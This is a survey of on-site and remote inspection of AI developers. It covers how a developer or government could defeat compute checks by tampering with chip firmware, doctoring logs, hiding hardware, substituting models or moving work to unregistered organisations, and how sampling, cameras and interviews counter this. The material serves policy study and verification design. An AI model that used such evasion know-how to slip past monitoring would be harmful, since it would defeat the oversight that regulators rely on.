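# Hardware tampering and concealment as threats to on-site inspection of AI developers

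## What inspectors check at an AI developer, and what could be changed first

In an on-site inspection, outsiders visit an AI developer's offices or data centres to check whether its claims about its AI systems are true or whether it has kept to a rule. The inspectors may be private auditors or may represent a national regulator, a foreign government or an international body. They examine computer chips, records, software and models, and they talk to staff. Nuclear and chemical arms control have long depended on such visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules on AI through its hardware, rates physical inspection "currently deployable" but says that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

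The developer controls nearly everything the inspectors will see until they arrive. It may have tampered with hardware, meaning that it changed a chip or measuring device so that the device reports falsely or stops reporting. It may also have hidden or disguised equipment, code, records or models to mislead the inspectors, which the technical literature calls obfuscation. Most of that literature concerns agreements that researchers have proposed, and its claims about cheating rest largely on reasoning from arms control and computer security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that many of the technologies under discussion still need to be built and stress-tested.

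A developer might own 100,000 AI chips and claim to have trained no model with more than 10²⁵ operations. An operation (in full, a floating-point operation, or FLOP) is one arithmetical step, and the total measures how much computation went into a model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most powerful systems of 2024 had used about 10²⁵. Rule-makers might limit this total because it roughly indicates how capable and risky a model is, and because large computations need many chips, which take up space and draw power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control, and the four that name a strict limit set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. The lowest figure comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*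 (2025), which devotes an article to checking that nobody uses existing chips for prohibited training.

### Who inspects whom

How much lying an inspector must allow for depends on the inspector's relationship with the developer. The risk is lowest between a company and its auditor, who work together and can often fix a problem before anyone publishes the findings. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade such audits by how much deception each could rule out. In a "limited assurance" audit, which might take a few weeks and cost $300,000 to $600,000, the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and would miss any intentional concealment. A "moderate assurance" audit takes months and relies on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They can catch negligence and cherry-picked test results, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving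 them. "High assurance" requires years of access to everything and should expose most concealment, provided nobody has compromised the monitoring equipment. Only "very high assurance", also called "treaty-grade", is meant to withstand a well-funded company that exploits every opening, and it would involve unannounced visits and destructive testing of sample chips. Brundage and colleagues judged high assurance very difficult at the time of writing and very high assurance infeasible.

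A regulator can punish developers that break the rules. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to monitor large training runs through the chips that carry them out. It points out that governments can impose civil and criminal penalties and require firms to keep records that prove compliance, as they do for financial transactions. Shavit expects law-abiding companies to comply, and negligent or criminal ones to break the rules if they think nobody will notice. A regulator therefore has to allow for false records and a concealed project at some of the firms it oversees, but usually not for an intelligence service helping them.

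Rival states have to allow for attempts by well-resourced governments to subvert the checks, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A government can do things that a company cannot. Shavit considers one that makes several firms each contribute a few chips to a single forbidden training run, so that an audit of any one firm finds very little. He also raises the possibility that the chipmaker colludes and builds a secret weakness into the chip before delivery. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief for policymakers, concludes that rivals would need hardware and software that can detect and respond to tampering, and would have to audit those components jointly for hidden backdoors. Some of the disagreement over whether inspection can work seems to come from whether the inspected party is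 a company or a government, because a safeguard that would satisfy a company's auditor may be close to worthless between hostile governments.

### What there is to examine

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Each chip has a serial number, often burned into it, which an inspector can read both on the device and through software. Inspectors can compare these numbers with the developer's declared inventory to confirm that a particular chip is still where it should be and that the owner has not secretly resold it. Counting chips also gives an upper bound on how much computation a developer could have done, but the bound is often too high to show whether the developer stayed within a limit. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so 10²⁵ operations take roughly 116,000 chip-days. The developer in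 the example could cross the limit in little more than a day of perfectly efficient work. Real runs are less efficient, but inspectors still need evidence of what the chips were doing.

Some of that evidence could come from firmware, the low-level software that controls how a device operates. The chipmaker usually writes it, and it is harder for a developer to replace than ordinary programs. In Shavit's design, the firmware keeps an activity log and, at random moments, copies part of the model's weights out of the chip's memory. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how a model behaves. Training adjusts them, so a copy made during a training run works as a fingerprint of that run. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could put false weights in memory just before each copy.

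A log entry tells inspectors little unless they can connect it to a history of how the weights were trained. The developer would therefore keep training records, which Shavit calls a training transcript, consisting of the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check whether the records lead to the weights in the log. They could also do compute accounting, which means subtracting the chip-hours used by all declared jobs from the chip-hours available and checking whether enough remain for a forbidden run. A gap might be evidence of deceit, but Brundage and colleagues note that it might equally show that the company does not understand its own activities very well.

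Three pieces of computer security recur in almost every proposal.

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. Changing the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can hand over the hash of a training record today without revealing the record, and an inspector who sees the record next year can tell whether anyone has altered it since. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed hashing the software of military systems for this reason, so that later inspectors would have a record of what the code should be. However, a hash does not help inspectors detect a record that was already false when the developer hashed it.

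Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which firmware or software it is running. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature remotely. The signature is reliable only if the secret key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart identify key extraction as the main security problem for chips that attest to their own location, because anyone who had the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere it was not.

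A trusted execution environment is a sealed region of a processor where a program can run without the machine's owner reading or changing it. Nvidia offers a version for its AI chips called Confidential Computing. An inspector could use it to test a model without seeing the model's weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. Both sides would approve the test program beforehand and receive only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this confidentiality would hold against every state.

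Inspectors may also read the code that trains and runs the models, and check the company's security measures, because a thief who copies the weights can use them without the company's safeguards. They may also interview staff. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking, two of which are interviews and whistleblower programmes. Both are simple, have precedents and need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know of a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

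### Visiting, looking from afar, or moving the evidence

Inspectors could test the 10²⁵ claim in different places. In an on-site inspection, they go to the data centre, compare serial numbers with the inventory, read logs on the machines and question the engineers in person.

With remote access, inspectors examine the same systems from elsewhere while everything stays on the developer's hardware. They might log in to query a model, or direct an employee who carries a camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists video walkthroughs directed by an auditor as a way to confirm where restricted chips are, and rates them relatively established but also relatively invasive. In remote measurement, devices at the site continuously record or transmit readings, such as how much electricity the chips draw. One such device is a network tap, which copies or fingerprints the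 data passing through a cable.

Under transferred access, the developer sends the evidence to another site for inspection. Shavit suggests that a developer unwilling to admit inspectors could send the chips they select to a neutral site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage. This is feasible because the chips generally sit in servers that staff can easily take out. Training records might go to a data centre secured jointly by both parties, where inspectors would rerun part of the work. These arrangements differ in who controls the equipment during the check, which matters for deception, but none of them undoes changes the developer made to a chip or file beforehand.

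### What could be false by the time inspectors arrive

In an early account of the problem, Wasil and colleagues examined ten methods of checking compliance with an AI agreement. They assumed that one party was trying to hide a violation and gave one or two examples of how it might evade each method. Three of the ten methods are on-site inspections.

| Place inspected | What inspectors would look at | Evasions listed | Main weakness |
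|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Chip identifiers, activity logs, total computing power, approved chip models, security, training records, signs of tampering | Concealing unauthorised hardware; doctoring logs | The host country must agree to the visit, which may leave time for concealment |
| Chip factory | Number and type of chips produced; whether chips contain the required mechanisms | Concealing manufacturing capability | Violations are hard to spot without highly specialised knowledge |
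| AI developer | Code, safety tests and safeguards, safety culture, interviews with key staff | Concealing code and intellectual property; finishing the work in an organisation not registered as an AI developer | Software is quick to change or hide |

These lists of concerns include no estimate of how often an evasion would succeed. Wasil and colleagues describe their survey as unsystematic and call for exercises in which one team plays the evader and another tries to catch it. They pair each weakness with a remedy from outside the inspection, such as a whistleblower who could direct inspectors to a room or system they would otherwise overlook.

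Each kind of falsification would mislead the inspector of the example developer in a different way. If the developer has altered a chip or its firmware, the device no longer keeps an accurate log, and the inspector who accepts that log wrongly concludes that the chip was idle or doing permitted work. How reliably a physical examination would expose the alteration is disputed. If the chip is sound but somebody has falsified the logs afterwards, the inspector adds up the declared jobs and wrongly concludes that they account for all the chip-hours, leaving none for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

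Concealed code leads the inspector to believe that the programs on display are all the programs that ran. Mittelsteadt discusses this difficulty for military drones. Many experts, he reports, hold that an inspector without full access to a system can never be certain that an unseen part of it does not contain the forbidden program. (He thinks that inspectors can avoid the problem by examining only the subsystems that matter to the rule, which is easier when the rule is about who fires a weapon than when it is about how much computation a company has used.)

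Model substitution means showing the inspector a different model from the one in use. The developer might present a smaller model with genuine training records, and the inspector would believe it was the company's largest. In a safety audit, the auditor would wrongly believe that the test results apply to the product, and a company can cause this mistake unintentionally. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers keep many versions of their models, some for internal research and some for particular customers, and that an audit can easily settle on the most visible or best-behaved version. Even if the auditor tests the right model, a later change to its filters or the tools it can use may make the findings out of date.

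If a developer hides hardware, the inspector may wrongly believe that the 100,000 chips on the inventory are all the chips there are. Koopmanschap and Barten try to estimate how many chips could be missed. Public research has traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Satellites reliably detect unconcealed data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. If owners try to conceal their data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Ten thousand H100s at full efficiency would perform 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days. The satellite figure comes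 from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may well do better. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions that a developer could also rent capacity in another country, which would avoid the need to hide a building.

Finally, the work may have moved to an organisation not registered as an AI developer. The inspector then finds a compliant company and wrongly concludes that the forbidden project does not exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 possible checks on AI research and groups those aimed at covert projects separately from the monitoring of declared organisations.

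That separation seems right, because a careful inspector with time and access has at least some chance of finding an altered chip, a false log or the wrong model in the building, but an on-site inspection cannot reveal hidden hardware or unregistered organisations elsewhere. Baker and colleagues accordingly divide the task into checking declared uses of computing power and establishing that there are no undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden capacity will fail first.

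### Why inspect a party that may be cheating

Most of the case for inspection assumes that a cheat does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell introduced this kind of opponent to cryptography in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cryptographers had traditionally considered two kinds of opponent, the "semi-honest", who follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and the "malicious", who will do anything. Aumann and Lindell added the "covert" adversary, who is willing to cheat but only if it is unlikely to be exposed. They argued that this describes many companies and governments, which could not tolerate the embarrassment and loss of reputation. A procedure then has a "deterrence factor", the minimum probability that it detects an attempt to cheat. In their basic protocol, one party sends two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check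 it, which gives a factor of one half. With ten copies, the factor rises to nine tenths. The procedure guarantees only a fair chance of exposing a cheat, but it is far more efficient than one that makes cheating impossible.

Shavit carries the assumption over to AI. His developer (the "prover", in technical papers) may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant to the inspector (the "verifier"). Inspectors can then work from a sample. Let q be the probability that a chip drawn at random holds a log entry from the forbidden run. The chance that s such chips all turn out clean is (1 − q)ˢ, so to catch the run with probability p inspectors need

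s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

If the example developer spreads its run over a month, it needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of its stock. If each chip makes a log entry every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of them will hold at least one entry by the end of the month, and q is about 3.6 per cent. Inspectors then need to check around 63 chips a month, or about 760 a year, for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. Shavit gives 771 a year for a run of almost exactly this size.

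The number is encouragingly small, but it strictly applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because inspectors cannot prove a violation from a log entry made before the model crossed the limit. They would therefore have to set their own threshold at half the legal one. Smaller runs require far more samples. For a model the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, inspectors would have to sample about 24,300 of the same 100,000 chips each year. The calculation also assumes that the inventory is complete and that a sampled chip either holds a true log or shows signs of tampering.

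A developer that is hiding something also risks exposing itself if it obstructs inspectors. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit, and Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without adequate justification. To look innocent, the developer must therefore let the inspectors in and defeat every check they make without leaving a trace.

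The assumption that the risk of being caught will deter cheating is weakest when the benefit of cheating is largest. Aumann and Lindell accept that a covert adversary weighs that risk against the benefit, and a government that expected a decisive advantage from a forbidden model might accept a 90 per cent risk, particularly if discovery came after training had finished and copies of the weights had spread. Mittelsteadt uses a stricter standard than detection alone, taken from the American arms-control official Paul Nitze, which requires inspectors to find a violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheat its benefit. To find violations in time, Shavit proposes setting the inspectors' threshold at a fraction of the limit and sampling continuously. Mittelsteadt adds that a check which falls short of Nitze's standard can still help if it leaves a would-be cheat unsure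 of escaping detection. A developer who is unsure will prefer tampering that could pass for an accident, such as a failed sensor or a log lost in routine maintenance, so the parties to an inspection agreement would have to settle in advance how many such accidents they will excuse.

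## The case for inspecting in person

The main argument for sending inspectors is that inspections could begin soon with existing tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts twenty hardware-based mechanisms by how close they are to use. Of its six verification methods, it rates only physical inspection as deployable today. The other five, which include remote attestation and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, need more engineering or research. The rating draws on earlier assessments that differ slightly. Barnett and colleagues saw no technological hurdle to periodic visits to data centres, while Wasil and colleagues thought inspections needed some further research but no breakthrough.

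Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion about rival governments. They think access can often make up for missing technology. They estimate that chips that can report their own location securely enough to satisfy a hostile state are at least two years away, but inspectors who can enter the building can see for themselves where the chips are. Countries would declare their AI data centres and register the chips inside, and inspectors would visit to check a random sample of the register. The inspectors would also install their own cameras facing the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies one.

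Scher and Thiergart think that the register and a programme of staff interviews could be ready within a year, and jointly monitored entrances within two. These times assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of them. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper, published in 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which employed both of them, says that visits could start almost immediately but would need a tighter and more detailed agreement than remote methods, because they require physical access. (The institute believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone, so it has a strong reason to hope that such an agreement is workable.)

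### What inspectors can do with existing tools

Most of these methods come from nuclear arms control. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed how nuclear inspectors work and found that they rely heavily on simple techniques, such as counting items, checking dimensions with tape measures and tipping cans of nuclear material to test their weight. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also uses tamper-evident seals and cameras. If these show that nobody has touched the material since the previous visit, inspectors can rely on the old count.

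Countries also have to declare what they hold at each site. Baker argues that this helps even when the declaration is false, because it forces a cheat to tell a more detailed lie. An inspector would need to know about many of a country's bases to disprove a national total of missiles, but a visit to one base could disprove a list that gives a number for each.

Baker argues that inspectors could track AI chips in much the same way, and matches each method of hiding them with a check. Random checks of serial numbers would reveal missing chips. The operator might claim that it has just shipped them elsewhere, so Baker suggests requiring every site to keep chips for a minimum period before sending them on. If extra chips are hidden among the declared ones, inspectors can count the chips in the server rooms. To find chips in rooms that supposedly have none, inspectors can search those rooms, compare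 the building with its declared floor plan and leave a camera behind. Staff might also move chips during the visit to keep ahead of the search, so Baker would post inspectors at the exits to check what leaves.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against secret stocks of chips, and three against tampering: examining sampled chips, video surveillance and human sources. He tentatively considers the whole arrangement highly reliable, partly because similar methods have worked well for nuclear weapons. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failure, but he acknowledges that they have faced few known attempts at serious cheating, so their record is a weaker test than it appears. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. AI chips have neither property, and Scher and Thiergart note that they are hard to distinguish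 from other computers at a distance.

Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary, who could presumably put a genuine number on a substitute chip. They would prefer each chip to have a secret key or a physical feature that nobody can reproduce. Many AI chips already have some version of this, but it is unclear how well it would withstand a government. An ordinary serial number is probably good enough for a company's auditor.

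Interviews can reveal things that counting cannot. Scher and Thiergart point out that most technical methods verify only narrow claims, while people can say whether a company has kept a loosely worded safety commitment or whether a second project exists. They propose holding interviews on neutral ground, guaranteeing interviewees' safety, and offering whistleblowers asylum and a way to report that withstands state surveillance. The IAEA's powers are a precedent for compelling some of this access. Baker reports that the agency has wide authority to interview people involved in a country's nuclear programme if the country has accepted an Additional Protocol, a stronger form of inspection agreement. A government willing to punish employees for talking could still make the interviews worthless.

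Inspectors can sometimes rule out a large training run from what they see, even though none of these methods shows what a working chip is computing. An unplugged chip is not training anything, and a camera can confirm that it stays unplugged. Inspectors could also look at how a data centre is wired. Chips that train a model together must exchange very large amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers users' questions mostly sends and receives text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest connecting chips at high speed only within groups of, for example, 128, and allowing only very slow connections between groups. The chips could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the developer's code.

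Slow cables may not prevent forbidden training runs for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) using machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. If those methods scale up, inspectors will depend more on records of what each chip has done.

### How many chips inspectors need to examine

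Inspectors can leave most chips alone as long as they, and not the developer, choose which ones to examine. The calculation used earlier for incriminating logs also works for missing chips. If a share q of the declared chips would give a violation away, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a developer has secretly moved 2,000 of its 100,000 chips to another building, q is 0.02. Fifty random checks would give inspectors a 64 per cent chance of finding a missing chip, and 114 would give them a 90 per cent chance. The same 114 checks would suffice if 20,000 chips were missing from a stock of a million, because the result depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. Smaller diversions take more checks to detect. If only 200 of the 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need about 1,150 checks for the same 90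 per cent chance.

For training logs, inspectors have to work out q from the size of the run. Shavit's full formula for the number of chips to inspect is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · Tₘ/T.

The table explains the symbols and gives values for two runs. Shavit published the result for the smaller run. The larger run is an additional example that uses his formula and his other settings.

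| Symbol | Meaning | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Operations above which a run counts as large | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| C | Chips the developer has declared | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
| a | Operations one chip performs in a day at full speed | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Length of the run in days | 365 | 365 |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period in days, and the longest acceptable delay between the end of the run and its discovery | 30 | 30 |
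| f | Copies of its weights that a chip logs per day, on average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | about 63 | about 12.5 |
| | Chips to inspect in a year | about 771 | about 152 |

The smaller run would take about 114,600 days (H/a) on a single chip. Finishing it in a year takes at least 314 chips, or 0.31 per cent of the stock. About 5 per cent of these chips (e⁻³) will have logged nothing during the 30-day monitoring period, which leaves 0.30 per cent of the stock with evidence. Inspectors must therefore check log(0.1)/log(1 − 0.0030), or about 771, chips over the year. Multiplying by the last term in the formula, Tₘ/T, gives about 63 a month.

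This term also shows why a patient developer gains so little. In the earlier example, a run of nearly the same size took a month and needed about 3,800 chips, yet inspectors had to check about 760 chips a year, almost the same number. The slower run uses fewer chips at any one time but gives inspectors more months in which to find one. (Shavit's caption gives T as 30 days, but his published figure of 771 matches a run that lasts a year.)

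The larger run is easier to catch, even though the developer has ten times as many chips, because the run is fifty times bigger and so uses a share of the stock five times as large. It needs about 15,900 chips for a year, or 1.6 per cent of the stock, so inspectors would have to examine only 12 or 13 a month. Inspection by sampling therefore works best against a developer that devotes a substantial part of its hardware to one forbidden model.

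These small numbers still depend on a complete inventory and working logs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this kind of logging would take one to five years to put in place, so the "existing technology" argument applies to checks on where chips are but not yet to Shavit's check on what they have done. Shavit also accepts that some chips would have to be exempt at first, because AI chips can run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and firmware has no straightforward way to identify which jobs to log. The guarantee would apply only to the chips that the developer lets inspectors monitor, and governments would have to press for a larger share over time.

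Shavit also assumes that every chip runs at full speed all the time, which no real training run achieves. At 40 per cent efficiency, the smaller run would occupy two and a half times as many chips and leave evidence on all of them, so inspectors would need only about 308 checks a year.

### Staff and cost

To catch a run that a government spreads across several companies, Shavit proposes treating all the world's AI chips as one stock and sampling from it, which takes many more inspections. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 a year to again have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

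Several of these inputs are now out of date. Shavit chose 10 million chips, more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but Koopmanschap and Barten now count 20.2 million. The number of inspections also depends on the chips' combined speed. If all 20.2 million were as fast as Shavit assumed, the job would need about 470 inspectors. If they were as fast as an H100 on average, about 160 would be enough. The size of the run matters even more. A run of 10²⁵ operations was still a projection when Shavit wrote, but the largest systems had reached it by 2024. Looking only for much larger runs would take far fewer inspectors, but a limit of 10²⁴, the lowest in the proposals discussed earlier, would take ten times as many.

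The rate of 1,000 chips per inspector, or about four each working day, is also a guess. Shavit thinks it especially plausible if the chips are sent to a central location, but that is different from visiting data centres. The total also excludes the people who would watch the cameras, conduct interviews or check training records. Still, it suggests that inspections would need hundreds or low thousands of staff, and governments have paid for inspectorates of that size before.

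Baker compares the wider burden of AI inspections with that of nuclear inspections. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while estimates of the number of large data centres in the world ranged from 100 to 1,000 when Baker wrote, and only some of those held advanced AI chips. If the average nuclear facility loses two days of output a year to inspections, the lost production is about 0.002 per cent of the world economy. For AI, Baker made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that AI chips produce the entire output of the world economy and that each chip examined puts 100 chips out of use for a day. The loss was still only about 0.006 per cent.

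Baker calls these calculations extremely rough, and the number of sites could be their weakest part. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state wanting to cheat would split its training among many modest data centres, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to cover relatively small sites too. Scher and Thiergart would prefer countries to gather their AI chips in a few monitored locations. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely, but could not choose where to keep them.

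### Intrusion and the gaps between visits

Developers may object that inspectors could steal secrets or sabotage equipment. Baker replies that countries have accepted similar risks around nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Host countries commonly escort inspectors throughout a visit and examine their equipment on arrival. Some of the cameras that inspectors install do not transmit live pictures. Baker also quotes a 1998 report in which the IAEA said there had been no substantiated case of the agency leaking safeguards information since 1970.

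The comparison is reassuring about serial numbers and cameras, which reveal little about a model, but less so about the contents of the chips. An inspector can count warheads under a cover, but somebody has to examine information about a training run to find out whether it broke a rule. Shavit's logs contain only hashes, so reading them would not expose the weights. Connecting a hash to a training record without revealing the record is a separate, harder problem. Baker's optimism depends on researchers developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data. He also thinks governments are less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they have given AI security a lower priority.

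As a practical precaution, Scher and Thiergart advise countries to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that a visit to a data centre does not expose a military site. They also recommend keeping AI chips apart from other computers, so that inspections disturb fewer unrelated businesses.

A developer might also follow the rules while inspectors are present and resume forbidden work after they leave. Logs partly address this, because inspectors can use them to check what a chip did weeks earlier, provided the logs have survived. Cameras and seals can catch some of what logs miss, such as someone removing a chip or reconnecting groups of chips with high-speed links. Their value depends on whether inspectors can tell if anyone has tampered with them.

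The most thorough response is to keep inspectors at the site permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at a total of three missile assembly plants on each other's territory, to check that the plants were not shipping a banned type of missile. According to Baker, 30 monitors lived and worked nearby. They watched the perimeter without entering the plants, using a fence with sensors or cameras to make sure that anything large enough to hold a missile left through a few designated gates. They measured loads leaving through these gates and X-rayed them when necessary. Scher and Thiergart propose the same for AI data centres. They think the fences and cameras that many sites already have would probably be sufficient if both sides could monitor them.

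Chips are much smaller than missiles, so monitors would have to open far more of what passes through the gate. A permanent team could do that, which would make removing hundreds of chips risky. But the team would not see a developer copying a model's weights to another site over a network, or using the data centre's chips for a forbidden run without moving anything. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties might also jointly monitor network traffic to detect weights leaving the building, which would require instruments on the cables.

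## The case for remote access and remote measurement

Some researchers would do most of the checking with instruments on the cables, which would keep recording after the inspectors leave. Others want remote access to replace visits in which auditors test a model at a company's offices. Remote measurement helps show what the chips have been doing, while remote access helps show what a model can do. An auditor with excellent remote access to one model could still know nothing about another that the developer was training in the same building.

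The reasons for preferring either to a visit are mostly practical. A visit needs a date, and a developer who learns the date can prepare. If inspectors already hold last month's readings, or hashes of them, the developer can no longer change the records unnoticed. Checks can also be frequent, because each one costs little. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a post by a group that makes software for remote audits, points out that auditors need not travel and companies need not host them. Fewer outsiders come near the developer's secrets, and a government may find a sensor less offensive than a foreign inspector. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, think that states may see on-site evaluation as an intrusion on their sovereignty and fear espionage. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

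### Testing a model from elsewhere

How much an auditor can learn remotely depends on what the developer's interface allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. As far as was publicly known in early 2024, most outside audits of the leading private models were of this kind. Casper and colleagues considered this level too weak because a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, and the auditor cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

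With white-box access, an auditor can read the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes on its way to an answer. The auditor can also train the model a little further (fine-tuning) to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it does not normally show. The risk for the developer is that an auditor who holds the weights can copy them. Casper and colleagues therefore describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis through an interface but cannot take the weights away. They use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to training data, source code and other information about how the developer built and uses the model.

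| What the auditor wants to do | Black-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask test questions and try hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search for weaknesses using the model's internal values | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study how the model reaches its answers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
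| Examine training data, source code and methods | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copy the weights | No | No | Yes | No |

Going by this comparison, an auditor who works through a good enough interface loses only the ability to copy the weights. Being on site adds little to the tests themselves, although it may help the auditor confirm which model is answering.

OpenMined describes how such an interface could work. The developer puts the real model and its records on a server and lets the auditor download mock versions. The auditor uses these to write an analysis and submits the code. If the developer approves the code, the server runs it on the real model and records, and the auditor downloads only the result. OpenMined compares this with the US government's research data centres, where approved researchers leave their electronic devices outside and work at a secure computer. An employee reviews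 and runs their code after they leave and sends them the results, so a visitor depends on the staff almost as much as a remote researcher would.

OpenMined is promoting its own software, and its approach has a weakness against a dishonest developer. Unless approval is automatic, the developer sees every test before it runs and can refuse an awkward one or prepare the model for it. Casper and colleagues found the same problem with black-box tests.

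Tlaie and Farrell also want auditors to see inside models, preferably on site. They think working on site gives full control over access to the weights and training data and makes theft less likely. But they consider mandatory on-site evaluation infeasible for now, because AI has no international authority like the IAEA and states would resist letting foreigners in. In the meantime, they suggest voluntary visits, and remote evaluation with strong safeguards.

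Tlaie and Farrell's list of threats explains the preference. Outsiders, from amateurs running ready-made scripts to governments trying to steal the weights, might break into the evaluation system. A contractor with a grudge might leak confidential information, and a careless evaluator might store a password where others can find it. Remote evaluation often involves several sites and suppliers, any of which might misconfigure a shared system or fail to install a security update. A very capable attacker might infer secrets from a machine's power use or timing. Tlaie and Farrell rate each threat by the skill and intent it requires. Accidentally publishing an access key requires neither, so remote evaluation poses risks to a developer even when no skilled or hostile attacker is involved.

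The safeguards were immature when Tlaie and Farrell wrote. Methods for computing on encrypted data were far from ready for large language models. They thought trusted execution environments were the most promising way to protect the developer's material, but did not know whether these could handle models with billions of parameters.

Nearly all of these threats are to the developer's secrets. They give developers a reason to prefer visits but have little bearing on how easily a developer could deceive a remote auditor. Tlaie and Farrell suggest guarding against such deception by checking the model's hash or digital signature before the evaluation. This would expose a developer who swapped the model after registering it, but not one who registered the wrong model.

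### What older treaties suggest

Arms control offers some evidence about when governments choose remote monitoring. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It came out of a two-day event at Uppsala University in April 2026, where participants worked with a treaty database. They found that inspectors who work for an international institution use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom the parties send to each other. The international organisation that watches for nuclear tests, for example, has a network of 337 facilities.

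Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site visits as a backup. A new organisation would gather data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and readings that developers volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when something looked wrong or a member state asked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want some anomalies to trigger a visit automatically, because states have tended not to demand special inspections of suspected violators with powerful allies.

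The finding shows who uses remote monitoring, but it does not show that remote monitoring detects more cheating. Institutions may use it more simply because they have more to monitor. The IAEA, for example, covers over 1,300 facilities. The comparison also applies better to some possible agreements than to others. Bilateral treaties in the database rely on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, so an agreement between only the United States and China would resemble the treaties in which remote monitoring is rarest.

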